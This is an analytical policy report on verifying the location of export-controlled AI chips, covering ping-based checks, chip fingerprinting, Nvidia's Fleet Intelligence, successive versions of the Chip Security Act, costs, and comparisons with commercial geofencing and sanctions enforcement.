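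The computing time *p* can introduce the same error. If an operator subtracts 10 milliseconds for computing and the owner finds a way to finish in 5, the calculated distance is 500 kilometres too short. The safe choice is to subtract nothing, which gives a larger circle.

Avellar and Grunewald accept that an owner with a faster connection than the ordinary internet could exploit this slack. It is unclear how much the owner could gain. IAPS found no published calculations, because most research on delay-based location assumes that cheaters lack such connections. Abdou's work on shortened delays was an exception, although part of it concerned ordinary pings.

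Adding delay is easier but less useful to a smuggler. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues showed in 2010 that added delay could move a machine's estimated location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of going undetected. Their attack targeted systems that estimate a machine's most likely location. It does not work against a system that only checks whether a chip is provably close to a landmark, because extra delay widens the circle of places the chip could be and makes its closeness harder to prove. According to AI Frontiers, a chip whose possible locations span the globe would itself look suspicious.

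The argument also assumes that the landmark servers report accurate times, but someone who took one over could report any times they liked. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Servers inside China would give better measurements there, but would also be easier for Chinese agencies to reach. GeoComply proposes that the servers ping one another to check their positions. This should catch a server that somebody has moved, but might miss one that reports accurate times for other servers and false times for chips.

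### Chips that share a key, and chips that have a fingerprint

A delay measurement can locate a chip only if the reply comes from that chip. GeoComply describes the secret key as "unextractable" and its signatures as impossible to forge. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident because the keys are part of Nvidia's Confidential Computing feature, which they say Nvidia did not design to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A smuggler has that access and can spend months attacking the chip in a laboratory.

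If someone copied a chip's key, another device in the permitted country could answer the landmark server's challenges while the chip worked in China. The server would then accurately measure the distance to that device instead of the chip.

James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told AI Frontiers that the key is a very small part of the chip and hard to remove. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, though a determined attacker might have them. Each chip has its own key, so someone diverting 2,000 chips would have to remove 2,000 keys and keep 2,000 decoys answering, unless a flaw exposed many keys at once. Even at the markups smuggled chips fetch in China, a smuggler would probably do this only if the work became routine.

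The chip's owner must also be unable to replace the software that handles the challenge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that H100s appear to have protection against owners reinstalling older built-in software, but judges it probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary. The survey considers a stronger design, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip, to which designers could easily add a location check. But it points out that a processor that secure could enforce rules on the chip remotely, which would reduce the need to know the chip's location.

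Tee and Happel propose to identify a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Happel works for TamperSec, a hardware-security company. Manufacturing leaves every chip slightly different, which affects how fast its parts work. In the test, many parts of the chip repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many starting numbers, or seeds. A landmark server would later pick a seed it had not used before, so the owner could not replay an old answer.

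The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to recognise the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match from two runs, they identified every chip.

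Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while the shortest round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 26 milliseconds, or 0.9% of that. If the owner could make the test run 1% faster, by improving the program or speeding up the chip, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide 2,900 kilometres. The two cities would also be hard to tell apart if the running time naturally varied by that much. A server could time a quick signed reply and take the fingerprint separately, but it would then have to rely on the key again to show that both came from the same chip.

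Recognising one chip out of 24 is also far easier than recognising one out of several hundred thousand. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and temperature changes, or whether an owner could compute them without the chip.

Alpay and Alpay also fingerprinted chips by measuring how long different parts of a chip take to reach its memory. One chip's fingerprint barely changed over six hours at full load. They told two chips apart perfectly, but the two were different products, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can distinguish thousands of chips of the same model. They suggest that a fingerprint could expose a decoy. They don't claim that it could force an unwilling owner to take part, since whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the test or cut the power.

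### Nvidia's location software

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a monitoring service for data centres, though Jensen Huang presented it to senators as a tool against smuggling. A program on each server sends Nvidia data on the condition of its chips, and Nvidia can check cryptographically that nobody has altered the chips. According to TechSpot, operators can also see their chips' locations on a map.

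Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is building location verification that uses the signal delay between chips and Nvidia's own servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Vlachakis (2026) reported for the Greek technology site Techblog that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia told him privately that it can locate its chips. Foster's account is second-hand, and even if Nvidia can locate a chip that is running its program, it may not be able to find one that isn't.

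Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* explains that the service shows machines on which the customer has installed the program and enrolled the chips, so a smuggler could avoid appearing in it by not enrolling. The service was voluntary when it began. When PC Guide covered it, Nvidia, which had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, was telling customers that its chips contain no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that timing a chip's replies would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing with it, or even exactly where it was.

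Nvidia changed its approach in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region would have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, the day before Huang answered House members' questions, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) said the requirement applied to "certain" overseas cloud providers.

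Compulsory enrolment helps because it makes a missing chip noticeable. Under the new requirement, Nvidia could compare the number of chips reporting with the number delivered, without waiting for an inspection like the one at Megaspeed. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have signed anything. But a company that is not a cloud provider, or that buys through a chain of small resellers, might fall outside the requirement.

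Older chips are another gap. *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a guide from Saturn Cloud, which sells software for running AI workloads, says the service offers attestation, or cryptographic proof that a chip's report is genuine, only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can report to the service but without that proof.

### Before the chip is switched on

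Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can answer a challenge only after somebody has installed it and connected it to a network, so the check misses any diversion during shipping or storage. Servers that go from a warehouse in Southeast Asia straight to China might never reply. The lack of replies would be the only evidence, and the owner could say that the servers were still waiting for a building or a power supply.

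Chips can also be moved after passing a check. According to GeoComply, The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained thousands of banned Blackwell chips this way. Operators had reportedly installed the chips in data centres in other countries, let inspectors see them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. Regular challenges would have shown that the chips had stopped responding, but not where they had gone.

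Some chips will stop responding simply because they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 export-controlled Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a company with Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would replace roughly 600 a year. Breakdowns could hide a small theft, but they could not explain the about 50,000 chips that Nvidia's inspectors did not find at Megaspeed.

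A regulator could shorten the blind period by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply. With a limit of 60 days after delivery, for example, a company could not claim indefinitely that its chips were in storage. But smugglers can move faster than that. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly reached China within weeks, so the chips could have been running there before the deadline for their first reply.

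## The Chip Security Act and the cost of checking

Nvidia adopted its location checks as company policy and could drop them. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to make exporters check that their chips have not gone to China or other barred countries. Congress had not passed it by 5 December 2026, and its sponsors have changed the wording substantially since they introduced it in May 2025.

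The first version of the bill would have required Commerce to mandate location verification on every covered chip, according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a replacement text by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The new text lets Commerce accept other methods, including audits. In June the bill's sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

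### Which chips and which checks

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) defines the covered chips by their export-control categories, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The rules would apply only to products designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming graphics cards would be exempt even if the buyer used them for AI, and so would ordinary processors and network switches.

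The amendment's duty begins when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not cover chips inside the United States, so Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker, could go on buying them there without any check. It also seems to leave out chips already running in foreign data centres, unless they are later re-exported or transferred.

Commerce could accept any of four mechanisms:

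- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that does, or be an organisation that Commerce considers reliable. The bill calls these statements attestations, but they have nothing to do with the secret key in a chip.
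- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware (the software built into a chip).
- Anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce names.

One mechanism is enough, and Commerce may ask for different ones in different regions or from different companies. It could accept a written statement from a large American cloud company in Sweden and demand pings from a new one in Malaysia. Huizenga's wording would also let Commerce decide not to tag any exported chips, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

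Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and two CSET colleagues judged methods of checking a chip's location by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar and Grunewald rated the effectiveness of a similar set of methods.

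| Method | Meets CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | In Huizenga's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Yes |
| Ping-based check | Yes | High | Yes |
| Sending chips in for inspection | No | High | No |
| Video inspection | No | Medium | No |
| Inventory software | No | Not rated | No |
| Company statement | Not reviewed | Not rated | Yes |

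The groups disagree about asking owners to send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald rated it higher, perhaps because they had in mind random requests at short notice. Neither group assessed company statements, the cheapest mechanism the amendment names. A statement could work well for a company that runs its own buildings and repairs its own machines, and the amendment requires American companies to certify that they keep this kind of control. A statement is much less useful if the company would rather not know where its chips are.

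CSET recommended that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. That would be stricter than the amendment, under which Commerce could accept a company statement without applying them.

### Deadlines

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text at length and criticises its deadlines. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, suspects that chip industry lobbying lengthened them. The periods in the table run from the day the bill becomes law, except those in the last row.

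| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks on exported chips | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report problems | 180 days | One year | One year, if Commerce chooses to impose it |
| Study of stronger checks | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Stronger checks | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study |

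Huizenga's amendment adds two steps before the first checks. Commerce would send Congress its choice of mechanisms within 210 days and publish draft rules within 270.

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, exporters might not have to check anything until December 2027, and stronger checks might not begin until December 2030. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 averages about 230,000 smuggled chips a year. At that rate, smugglers would move about another 230,000 chips between the signing and the first deadline. Commerce could, however, act before either deadline.

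### Reports instead of refusals

A betting site refuses a bet when the bettor fails a location check, but under the Chip Security Act, a chip that failed one would keep working, and BIS would at most receive a report.

The 2025 bill required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March text requires a report if, after a reasonable time to repair or recheck it, a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. This is stricter because an exporter would have to report a chip that had only stopped responding. But it covers fewer kinds of diversion. A chip that moved from Malaysia to Thailand would not trigger a report, and neither would one that stayed in Malaysia while people in China secretly took control of its owner.

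Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce's rule "may include" a duty for exporters to report failed checks. If Commerce left it out, an exporter would not have to report a failed check unless some other rule required it.

The amendment also has a clause stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here presumably means that the chip would stop or slow down outside its permitted area. The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. AGORA's copy of the 2025 bill has no such clause, and it directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Huizenga's list of studies omits this.

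The clause establishes only that this law does not require a kill switch. It does not ban one, and another clause preserves whatever powers Commerce already has under other laws. The final defence bill may word the kill-switch clause differently.

After a report, BIS would have to investigate and, if it found a violation, seek penalties under existing export law. To do this, it needs to know where each chip should be. The amendment allows but does not require BIS to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and to demand this information from designers, sellers and distributors. Existing records are a poor substitute. Avellar and Grunewald explain that export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now. Only one group of pre-approved data centres has to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Rehman wants the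 record to be compulsory, and the case for this is good, since BIS cannot tell which chips are missing without one.

BIS might also struggle with the number of reports. If exporters had a million covered chips abroad and 0.45% broke down each year, the rate at the supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 4,500 a year would stop responding because of breakdowns alone, not counting network faults. Exporters could explain most of these during the time allowed for repairs, but somebody would have to decide which explanations to believe.

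### Where the bill stands

In July 2026, congressional sources expected the Senate's defence bill to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

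A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to putting "negative content about China" into the defence bill and warned of damage to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the statement, the spokesperson did not discuss whether the location checks would work.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico). He did so shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. Negotiators had not released the bill's text by 4 December but expected to within days.

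The Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to have a different chip measure removed from the defence bill.

### What checking would cost

IAPS estimates that the firmware for ping-based checks would cost under $1 million to write, and that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS has argued for location checks but does not sell them.

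These sums are small compared with the price of the chips. If the landmark servers checked only Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, the highest estimate would come to about $92 per chip a year, or 0.3% of the average price of $34,000. IAPS's figures would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred or more before the servers cost a substantial fraction of the chips' price. But the figures cover only firmware and servers, and the larger expense may be paying people to follow up when a chip fails to respond.

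The government's cost estimate is also low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the March text, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. That comes to $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. The employees' listed duties are writing the rules, processing licences, looking for unlicensed exporters and preparing reports to Congress, but not following up failed checks. If all ten worked only on failed checks, the 4,500 breakdowns in the example above would give each nearly two cases per working day.

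The Budget Office also found that the bill's costs to private companies would stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats such costs as significant. But it counted only what companies that don't need an export licence would spend on giving information to the Commerce Department. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and the law does not treat new licence conditions as a cost that Congress imposes. The estimate therefore leaves out what audits or pings would cost Nvidia and its customers.

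Inspections cost more because they take people's time. The $12.5 million a year in IAPS's highest estimate would pay for about 52 BIS employees at $240,000 each, before travel costs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the inspections, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### CSET's comparison

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had met its criteria. For each scenario, the model estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

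How far to trust this result depends on what happens when smugglers try to evade the checks. A simple version of the comparison shows why. If a method examines a share *s* of the diverted chips, recognises a share *r* of those it examines and costs *K*, then out of *N* diverted chips it finds

*N* × *s* × *r* ÷ *K*

per dollar. Pings do well on *s* because the servers can challenge every chip that is connected, while inspectors can visit only some of the sites. Suppose that inspecting every site would cost ten times as much as pinging every chip, and that inspectors recognise every diversion. Inspections would then come out ahead only if the pings recognised fewer than one diverted chip in ten.

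The factor of ten is invented, but any realistic figure would leave pings with a large margin for error. Ordinary smugglers who ignored the pings would not use up that margin, but a state that learned to copy the keys from one model of chip might, because *r* could then fall close to zero for every chip of that model at once. Simulating more scenarios does not help with this unless some of them include such a failure. By contrast, dummy servers that fool one team of inspectors do not automatically fool all the others.

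The number of chips found per dollar also leaves out how quickly a method finds them and what investigators can do next. With one audit a year, a chip that goes missing on a random date stays unnoticed for six months on average, even if nobody deceives the auditors. A daily ping would reveal by the next day that the chip had stopped responding. But an inspector can do things a landmark server cannot, such as question staff, look at invoices and open boxes.

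Feldgoise therefore recommended supplementing pings with inspections, especially to follow up suspicions, and said that pings have serious limitations too. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar arrangement, in which pings run continuously and inspectors go where something looks wrong. This makes sense when smuggling is concentrated. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed revealed a large shortfall, presumably at little cost, but Nvidia had to know which company to visit.

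Neither method's effect on smuggling is easy to predict. Location checks would make smugglers spend money on evading them. Feldgoise thinks this could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has questioned whether the requirements are feasible. This was a reasonable complaint about the 2025 bill, which required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days. It applies less well to the later texts. Under those, Commerce has a year to set requirements, may require only techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and can accept an audit where pings do not work. Avellar and Grunewald included ping-based checks among the methods they think governments and companies could put in place in about a year.

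Nvidia's own conduct also weakens the objection that such a check is impossible. The company privately told Representative Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in saying this. But Nvidia has since required overseas cloud companies to run such a check, Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

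The rest of the objection is about reliability. Nvidia can get a cooperative customer to install a program, but a law against smuggling needs a check that works on customers who are trying to defeat it. Fleet Intelligence cannot verify that reports from the older Hopper chips are genuine, so those chips would be the hardest to cover without changing the hardware.

### Security and customers' trust

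Any program that answers messages from outside a data centre might contain a flaw that attackers could exploit. Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to study whether stronger checks would introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs those checks. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security.

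Foreign buyers' trust is harder to secure by law. A buyer may believe that a ping reveals only a rough location but still worry that a later software update will do more, with no easy way to check. The clause on kill switches offers some reassurance, though Commerce keeps its other powers. The amendment also tells Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

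If buyers did turn to foreign chips, Commerce could waive the requirements. It would have to find that the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance.

Some buyers may gain from the checks. The amendment asks Commerce to recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. A data centre in Malaysia, whose supplier now needs a licence, might be willing to answer pings if that made the licence unnecessary. But Commerce would only have to make recommendations, so buyers cannot count on looser controls.

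### Audits that owners can prepare for

Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic". The bill allows periodic audits but does not require them to be random or unannounced, so owners with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones.

The Super Micro case supports this, because the dummy servers were allegedly relabelled before an inspection that the smugglers knew was coming. A surprise inspection would have made the relabelling harder, although the dummies were already in the warehouse.

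"Periodic" does not rule out surprise inspections, and Commerce could require random audits when it writes the rules. Avellar and Grunewald say that inspections could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's record. Their procedure still gives some warning, because the company has to supply an inventory, a map of the racks and the names of its representatives beforehand. BIS could routinely ask every data centre for these documents, so that a request would not reveal which one it was about to visit.

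## What carries over from commercial geofencing to chips

Evaders in the commercial cases ranged from viewers saving $181 on basketball to an army steering drones, so no single result applies directly to chips. The table compares what evasion was worth, what it cost and who wanted to stop it. Several of the Starlink and chip figures come from allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | What the evader gains | What evasion costs | What being caught costs | What is known of detection | Who wants the check to work |
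|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed US betting sites | A legal bet; one Californian's accounts held nearly $93,000 | Not published | The money in the account | No detection rate | The state, and operators that could lose their licences |
| Polymarket's offshore site | A larger market than the legal app | A VPN, about $7 to $13 a month | Usually nothing | No detection rate; Americans may account for 30% of trading | The regulator, more than the company |
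| Streaming | More titles, or a lower price ($181 less for NBA League Pass) | A VPN, about $7 to $13 a month | An error message | 99.1% of VPNs in a test GeoComply announced; no detection rate for household addresses | Rights owners, more than the services |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Trading on an American exchange from a sanctioned country | Often nothing | Little for the customer; 6% to 1,083% of the transactions' value for the company | No detection rate | The Treasury, and some of the companies |
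| Laptop farms | About $43,000 to $55,000 in pay per employer | 1% to 14% of revenue for the hosts | The job for the worker; 92 to 108 months in prison for three hosts and organisers | No detection rate | Employers and the US government |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Internet access and drone control at the front | A smuggled terminal, plus about $30 to register it | The connection; up to 12 years in prison for an accomplice | No detection rate | Ukraine and, since February 2026, SpaceX |
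| AI chips | $10,400 to $26,500 per chip above the purchase price | Brokers, shipping and false papers; no published total | The chips; up to 20 years in prison | No detection rate; Epoch AI assumed 25% | The US government, more than the sellers |

The only measured rate in the table comes from the company that sells the product, and it probably leaves out many of the household IP addresses that VPN firms reserve for streaming services. Nobody can rank the other geofences by how much evasion they stop, because the table has no measured rates for them. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise compared chip smuggling to an iceberg because researchers see only detected diversion. If 90% of smuggling is hidden rather than 50%, the same known cases imply a total five times as large.

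Most of the documented failures were at companies that gained from evasion or lost little from it. Polymarket earned money from American traders, and ShapeShift ignored Iranian addresses in its own logs. TradeStation is an exception because it wanted its block to work and broke it by accident.

Chip sellers have mixed motives. They earn the full price of a chip whether or not the buyer diverts it, but a scandal like Megaspeed can cost them far more than one customer's orders. Representative Foster says Nvidia never put its private assurance about chip tracking in writing, according to Newsroom America. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

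Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* from Tom's Hardware. If the sources are right, tracking is practical for an owner who wants it. But Alphabet has no reason to deceive its own system, so its experience is poor evidence of how well tracking would work against smugglers.

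### The argument from sanctions practice

GeoComply and the American Security Fund make the best case for applying commercial practice to chips, and they base it on the Treasury's sanctions. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, expects online financial companies to know where their users are and recommends using location data to find out. OFAC, the Justice Department and FinCEN have together imposed billions of dollars in fines. GeoComply argues that if location checks can serve national security in finance, "the same concept can support the same goals with respect to advanced chips".

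This is a good argument because the Treasury acted without waiting for a perfect location check. An ordinary IP address lookup stopped many Iranian users of Exodus until support staff told them about VPNs. OFAC also gives companies credit for improving their controls. When it settled with CoinList, a cryptocurrency platform, for $1.2 million in 2023, it treated the company's new VPN detection as a mitigating factor, according to FTI Consulting's *The Strategic Opportunity Hidden in Your Sanctions Compliance Program* (2026). FTI, which sells compliance advice, found that OFAC cited missing or faulty location controls in 11 of its 53 enforcement actions from 2022 to 2025.

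GeoComply overstates the precedent, though. It writes that OFAC "requires" companies to know their users' locations, but OFAC's *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* only recommends location tools. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry*, describes the contents as "practical suggestions". Companies are under pressure to use these tools because they are strictly liable for sanctions violations.

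Binance's $4.3 billion penalty alone justifies the word "billions", and it covered money laundering as well. OFAC's own penalties and settlements came to about $49 million in 2024 and over $265 million in 2025, according to Sidley, and a single action against a venture capital firm made up 81% of the 2025 total. A fine for a missing or faulty check is evidence that the check failed, and a large total does not show how many Iranians the working checks keep out.

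The technology also differs, since most of the sanctions cases centered on IP addresses. On the page advertising its chip product, *Location verification for export controls*, GeoComply acknowledges that IP address databases alone are "not designed to support the level of assurance" that export compliance demands. The company is therefore citing the success of one method to support the use of another.

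The liability rules behind commercial geofencing are the more useful part of the precedent, but US export law shares them only in part. An exchange can be liable for a customer in Iran it knew nothing about, whereas Nvidia is liable for a reseller's diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the reseller's intent. A location check could narrow this difference, because a chipmaker whose system listed 5,000 chips that had stopped replying would struggle to claim it had seen no warning sign.

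OFAC has applied similar reasoning to data that companies collected and ignored. In 2023, daVinci Payments paid $206,213 for 12,378 prohibited transactions, although it held IP addresses that would have revealed the risk. A penalty of about $17 per transaction would not deter a company selling $34,000 chips. If Commerce copied the Treasury's approach, it would have to set penalties in proportion to the value of the chips.

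Export control also has a precedent for location checks. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a BIS scheme under which certain data centre operators could get approval only if they could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS named delay-based checks as one possible method. The scheme was part of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which was no longer in effect by May 2025, so it provides a legal model but no record of results.

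### When evasion stops paying

Suppose an evader gains *G* if the scheme succeeds, spends *C* on evasion either way, and loses a further *L* if caught. If the chance of capture is *q*, the expected profit is

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L* − *C*

Evasion loses money on average when the chance of capture, *q*, exceeds (*G* − *C*) ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from evasion, *C* is its cost and *L* is the loss if caught. With a gain of $100,000, a cost of $10,000 and a loss of $300,000, the break-even chance of capture is $90,000 ÷ $400,000, or 22.5%.

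The table applies the formula to other evaders. The viewer's cost is a year of ExpressVPN at its long-plan price. The two chip dealers' gains are the gross margins in two of the cases Epoch AI lists, and their loss is the price they paid for the chip. The $5,000 they spend on evasion is invented because nobody has published a figure.

| Evader | Gain | Cost | Loss if caught | Evasion stops paying above |
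|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $100,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 | 22.5% |
| The same evader with nothing to lose | $100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 90% |
| Viewer buying NBA League Pass at the Indian price | $181 | $80 | $0 | 56% |
| Chip dealer with a high margin | $26,500 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 42% |
| Chip dealer with a low margin | $10,400 | $5,000 | $37,500 | 11% |

A viewer who uses a VPN risks almost nothing, so a streaming service has to block more than half of all attempts before the VPN is no longer worth its price. A low-margin chip dealer is much easier to deter, because each lost chip wipes out the profit on several others.

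Raising the cost of evasion also affects the two dealers differently. If a location check added $500 to the cost of smuggling a chip, each threshold would fall by only about one percentage point. If it added $5,000, the high-margin dealer's threshold would fall to 32%, but the other dealer's would fall below 1%, so almost any risk would make that dealer's trade unprofitable. Even an imperfect check might therefore stop some of the smuggling.

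Dealers' margins will not stay fixed, however. CNAS (2026) argues that chip shortages make it more urgent to stop smuggling. Shortages may also make smuggling harder to stop, because they raise the price a dealer can charge in China. If a check stopped half the dealers, the others could probably charge more.

The formula also overstates the chance of capture, because a dealer whose chips fail a location check loses money only if somebody seizes the chips, refuses further sales or prosecutes. Suppose a check flags 90% of diverted chips and investigators secure a penalty for one flag in ten. The chance of capture is then 9%, which is too low to deter even the low-margin dealer. Hiring another investigator might therefore deter more diversion than making the location check more accurate. A prison sentence is also hard to value in dollars, and it deters only people whom American prosecutors can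 reach.

### A state has more money and holds the hardware

The strongest argument against relying on commercial experience is that no bookmaker or film studio has faced an opponent like the Chinese state. A bettor spends perhaps $13 a month to get around a geofence, while a state could pay for a laboratory, private fibre lines and bribes. A bookmaker also decides whether to take each bet, whereas whoever has a smuggled chip controls the building it is in and the network it uses, and can work on the chip for as long as it takes.

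The state also has a large incentive to get the chips. GeoComply cites a CNAS estimate that smuggled chips provide up to 40% of China's capacity to train AI models and up to 30% of its capacity to run them. If these upper limits are even roughly right, fines will not deter a state that wants the chips, much like the evader in the table who has nothing to lose.

The most valuable thing a state could buy is a way to copy the secret keys out of the chips, which Tee and Happel consider possible for someone with physical access. Suppose, using invented figures, that the technique cost $50 million to develop and $2,000 to apply to each chip. Spread over 100,000 chips, the total would be $2,500 a chip, a small part of the markup. A dealer with a single order of 2,000 chips would pay $27,000 a chip, slightly more than the higher of the two margins. The check would then stop independent dealers, unless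 a state shared its technique with them, but it wouldn't stop the state.

Supporters of location checks accept much of this. Avellar and Grunewald write that any single tool can probably be evaded, but that a tool is useful if it makes evasion more costly. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that enforcement aims mainly to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. Court cases and journalists have revealed just over ten schemes so far. A few good leads could therefore matter a great deal, as Megaspeed's shortfall of about 50,000 chips suggests.

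Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. The warning counts against relying on pings alone, but much less against using them alongside inspections and checks on buyers.

A state may not need to attack the chips, because it can set up a company in a permitted country, rent computing power or recruit one of the seller's employees. Laptop-farm customers and Starlink smugglers used such methods on smaller budgets. China would probably try them before paying $50 million for a laboratory attack, so a stronger key would add little protection while these methods remain available.

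### Disguised connections and falsified positions

VPNs are the most common way to get around a commercial geofence, but they are the least useful against a well-designed chip check because a VPN server near the landmark cannot sign the chip's reply.

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, argued otherwise about the first version of the bill, writing that location pings "can be routed through proxy networks or disabled with relative ease" (Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*). Proxies don't defeat a check that times a signed reply, because a detour adds delay and makes the chip look further away. But Hoefer is right that an owner can disable the check, by unplugging the chip from the network. A chip regulator therefore has to treat a missing reply as a warning sign, while a bookmaker can ignore one because a customer who doesn't connect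 can't place a bet.

Hard Rock's New Jersey gambling site failed to stop falsified positions because it let the player's own computer establish the location. A ping check avoids this problem because the landmark server measures the time and the chip supplies only a signature. But if the operator subtracted the computing time stated by the chip's owner, the result would again depend on information the user could falsify.

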